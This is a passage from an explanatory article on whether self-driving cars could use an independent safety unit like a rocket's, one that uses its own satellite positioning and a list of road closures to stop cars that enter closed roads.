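| An independent unit with its own sensors | Partly: some cars have separate collision avoidance, but it may not react to an empty closed lane |
| A simple rule about where the vehicle may go | For closures on an accurate list, but not for smoke or a stopped school bus |
| A safe way to end the trip at almost any moment | Usually at low speed, but not in fast traffic |
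| A human with no better information than the computer | No: a person may recognize what the software has misread |

The closest equivalent to a rocket's system would be a separate unit in the car with its own satellite receiver, motion sensors and list of closed roads. It would slow or stop the car if the car entered a closed road, whatever the driving software had concluded about the cones. Like the rocket's unit, it would check where the vehicle was going instead of whether its parts worked, and it would act without a person having to notice the problem.

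Satellite positioning alone is accurate only to within a few meters. That is precise enough for a rocket's corridor, which is typically kilometers wide, but a traffic lane is about 3.6 meters wide. The unit could detect that a car was on a closed ramp more easily than it could determine which of two neighboring lanes the car was in. Cameras and lidar would make the position more precise, but the unit would then share sensors with the system it is supposed to check.

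The unit would also need a current list of closures from the road authorities. The unit might have stopped the cars that drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix, where the authorities had planned the work. It would have been less reliable on May 18 in the Bay Area, where cars crossed a line of cones from one freeway lane into another.
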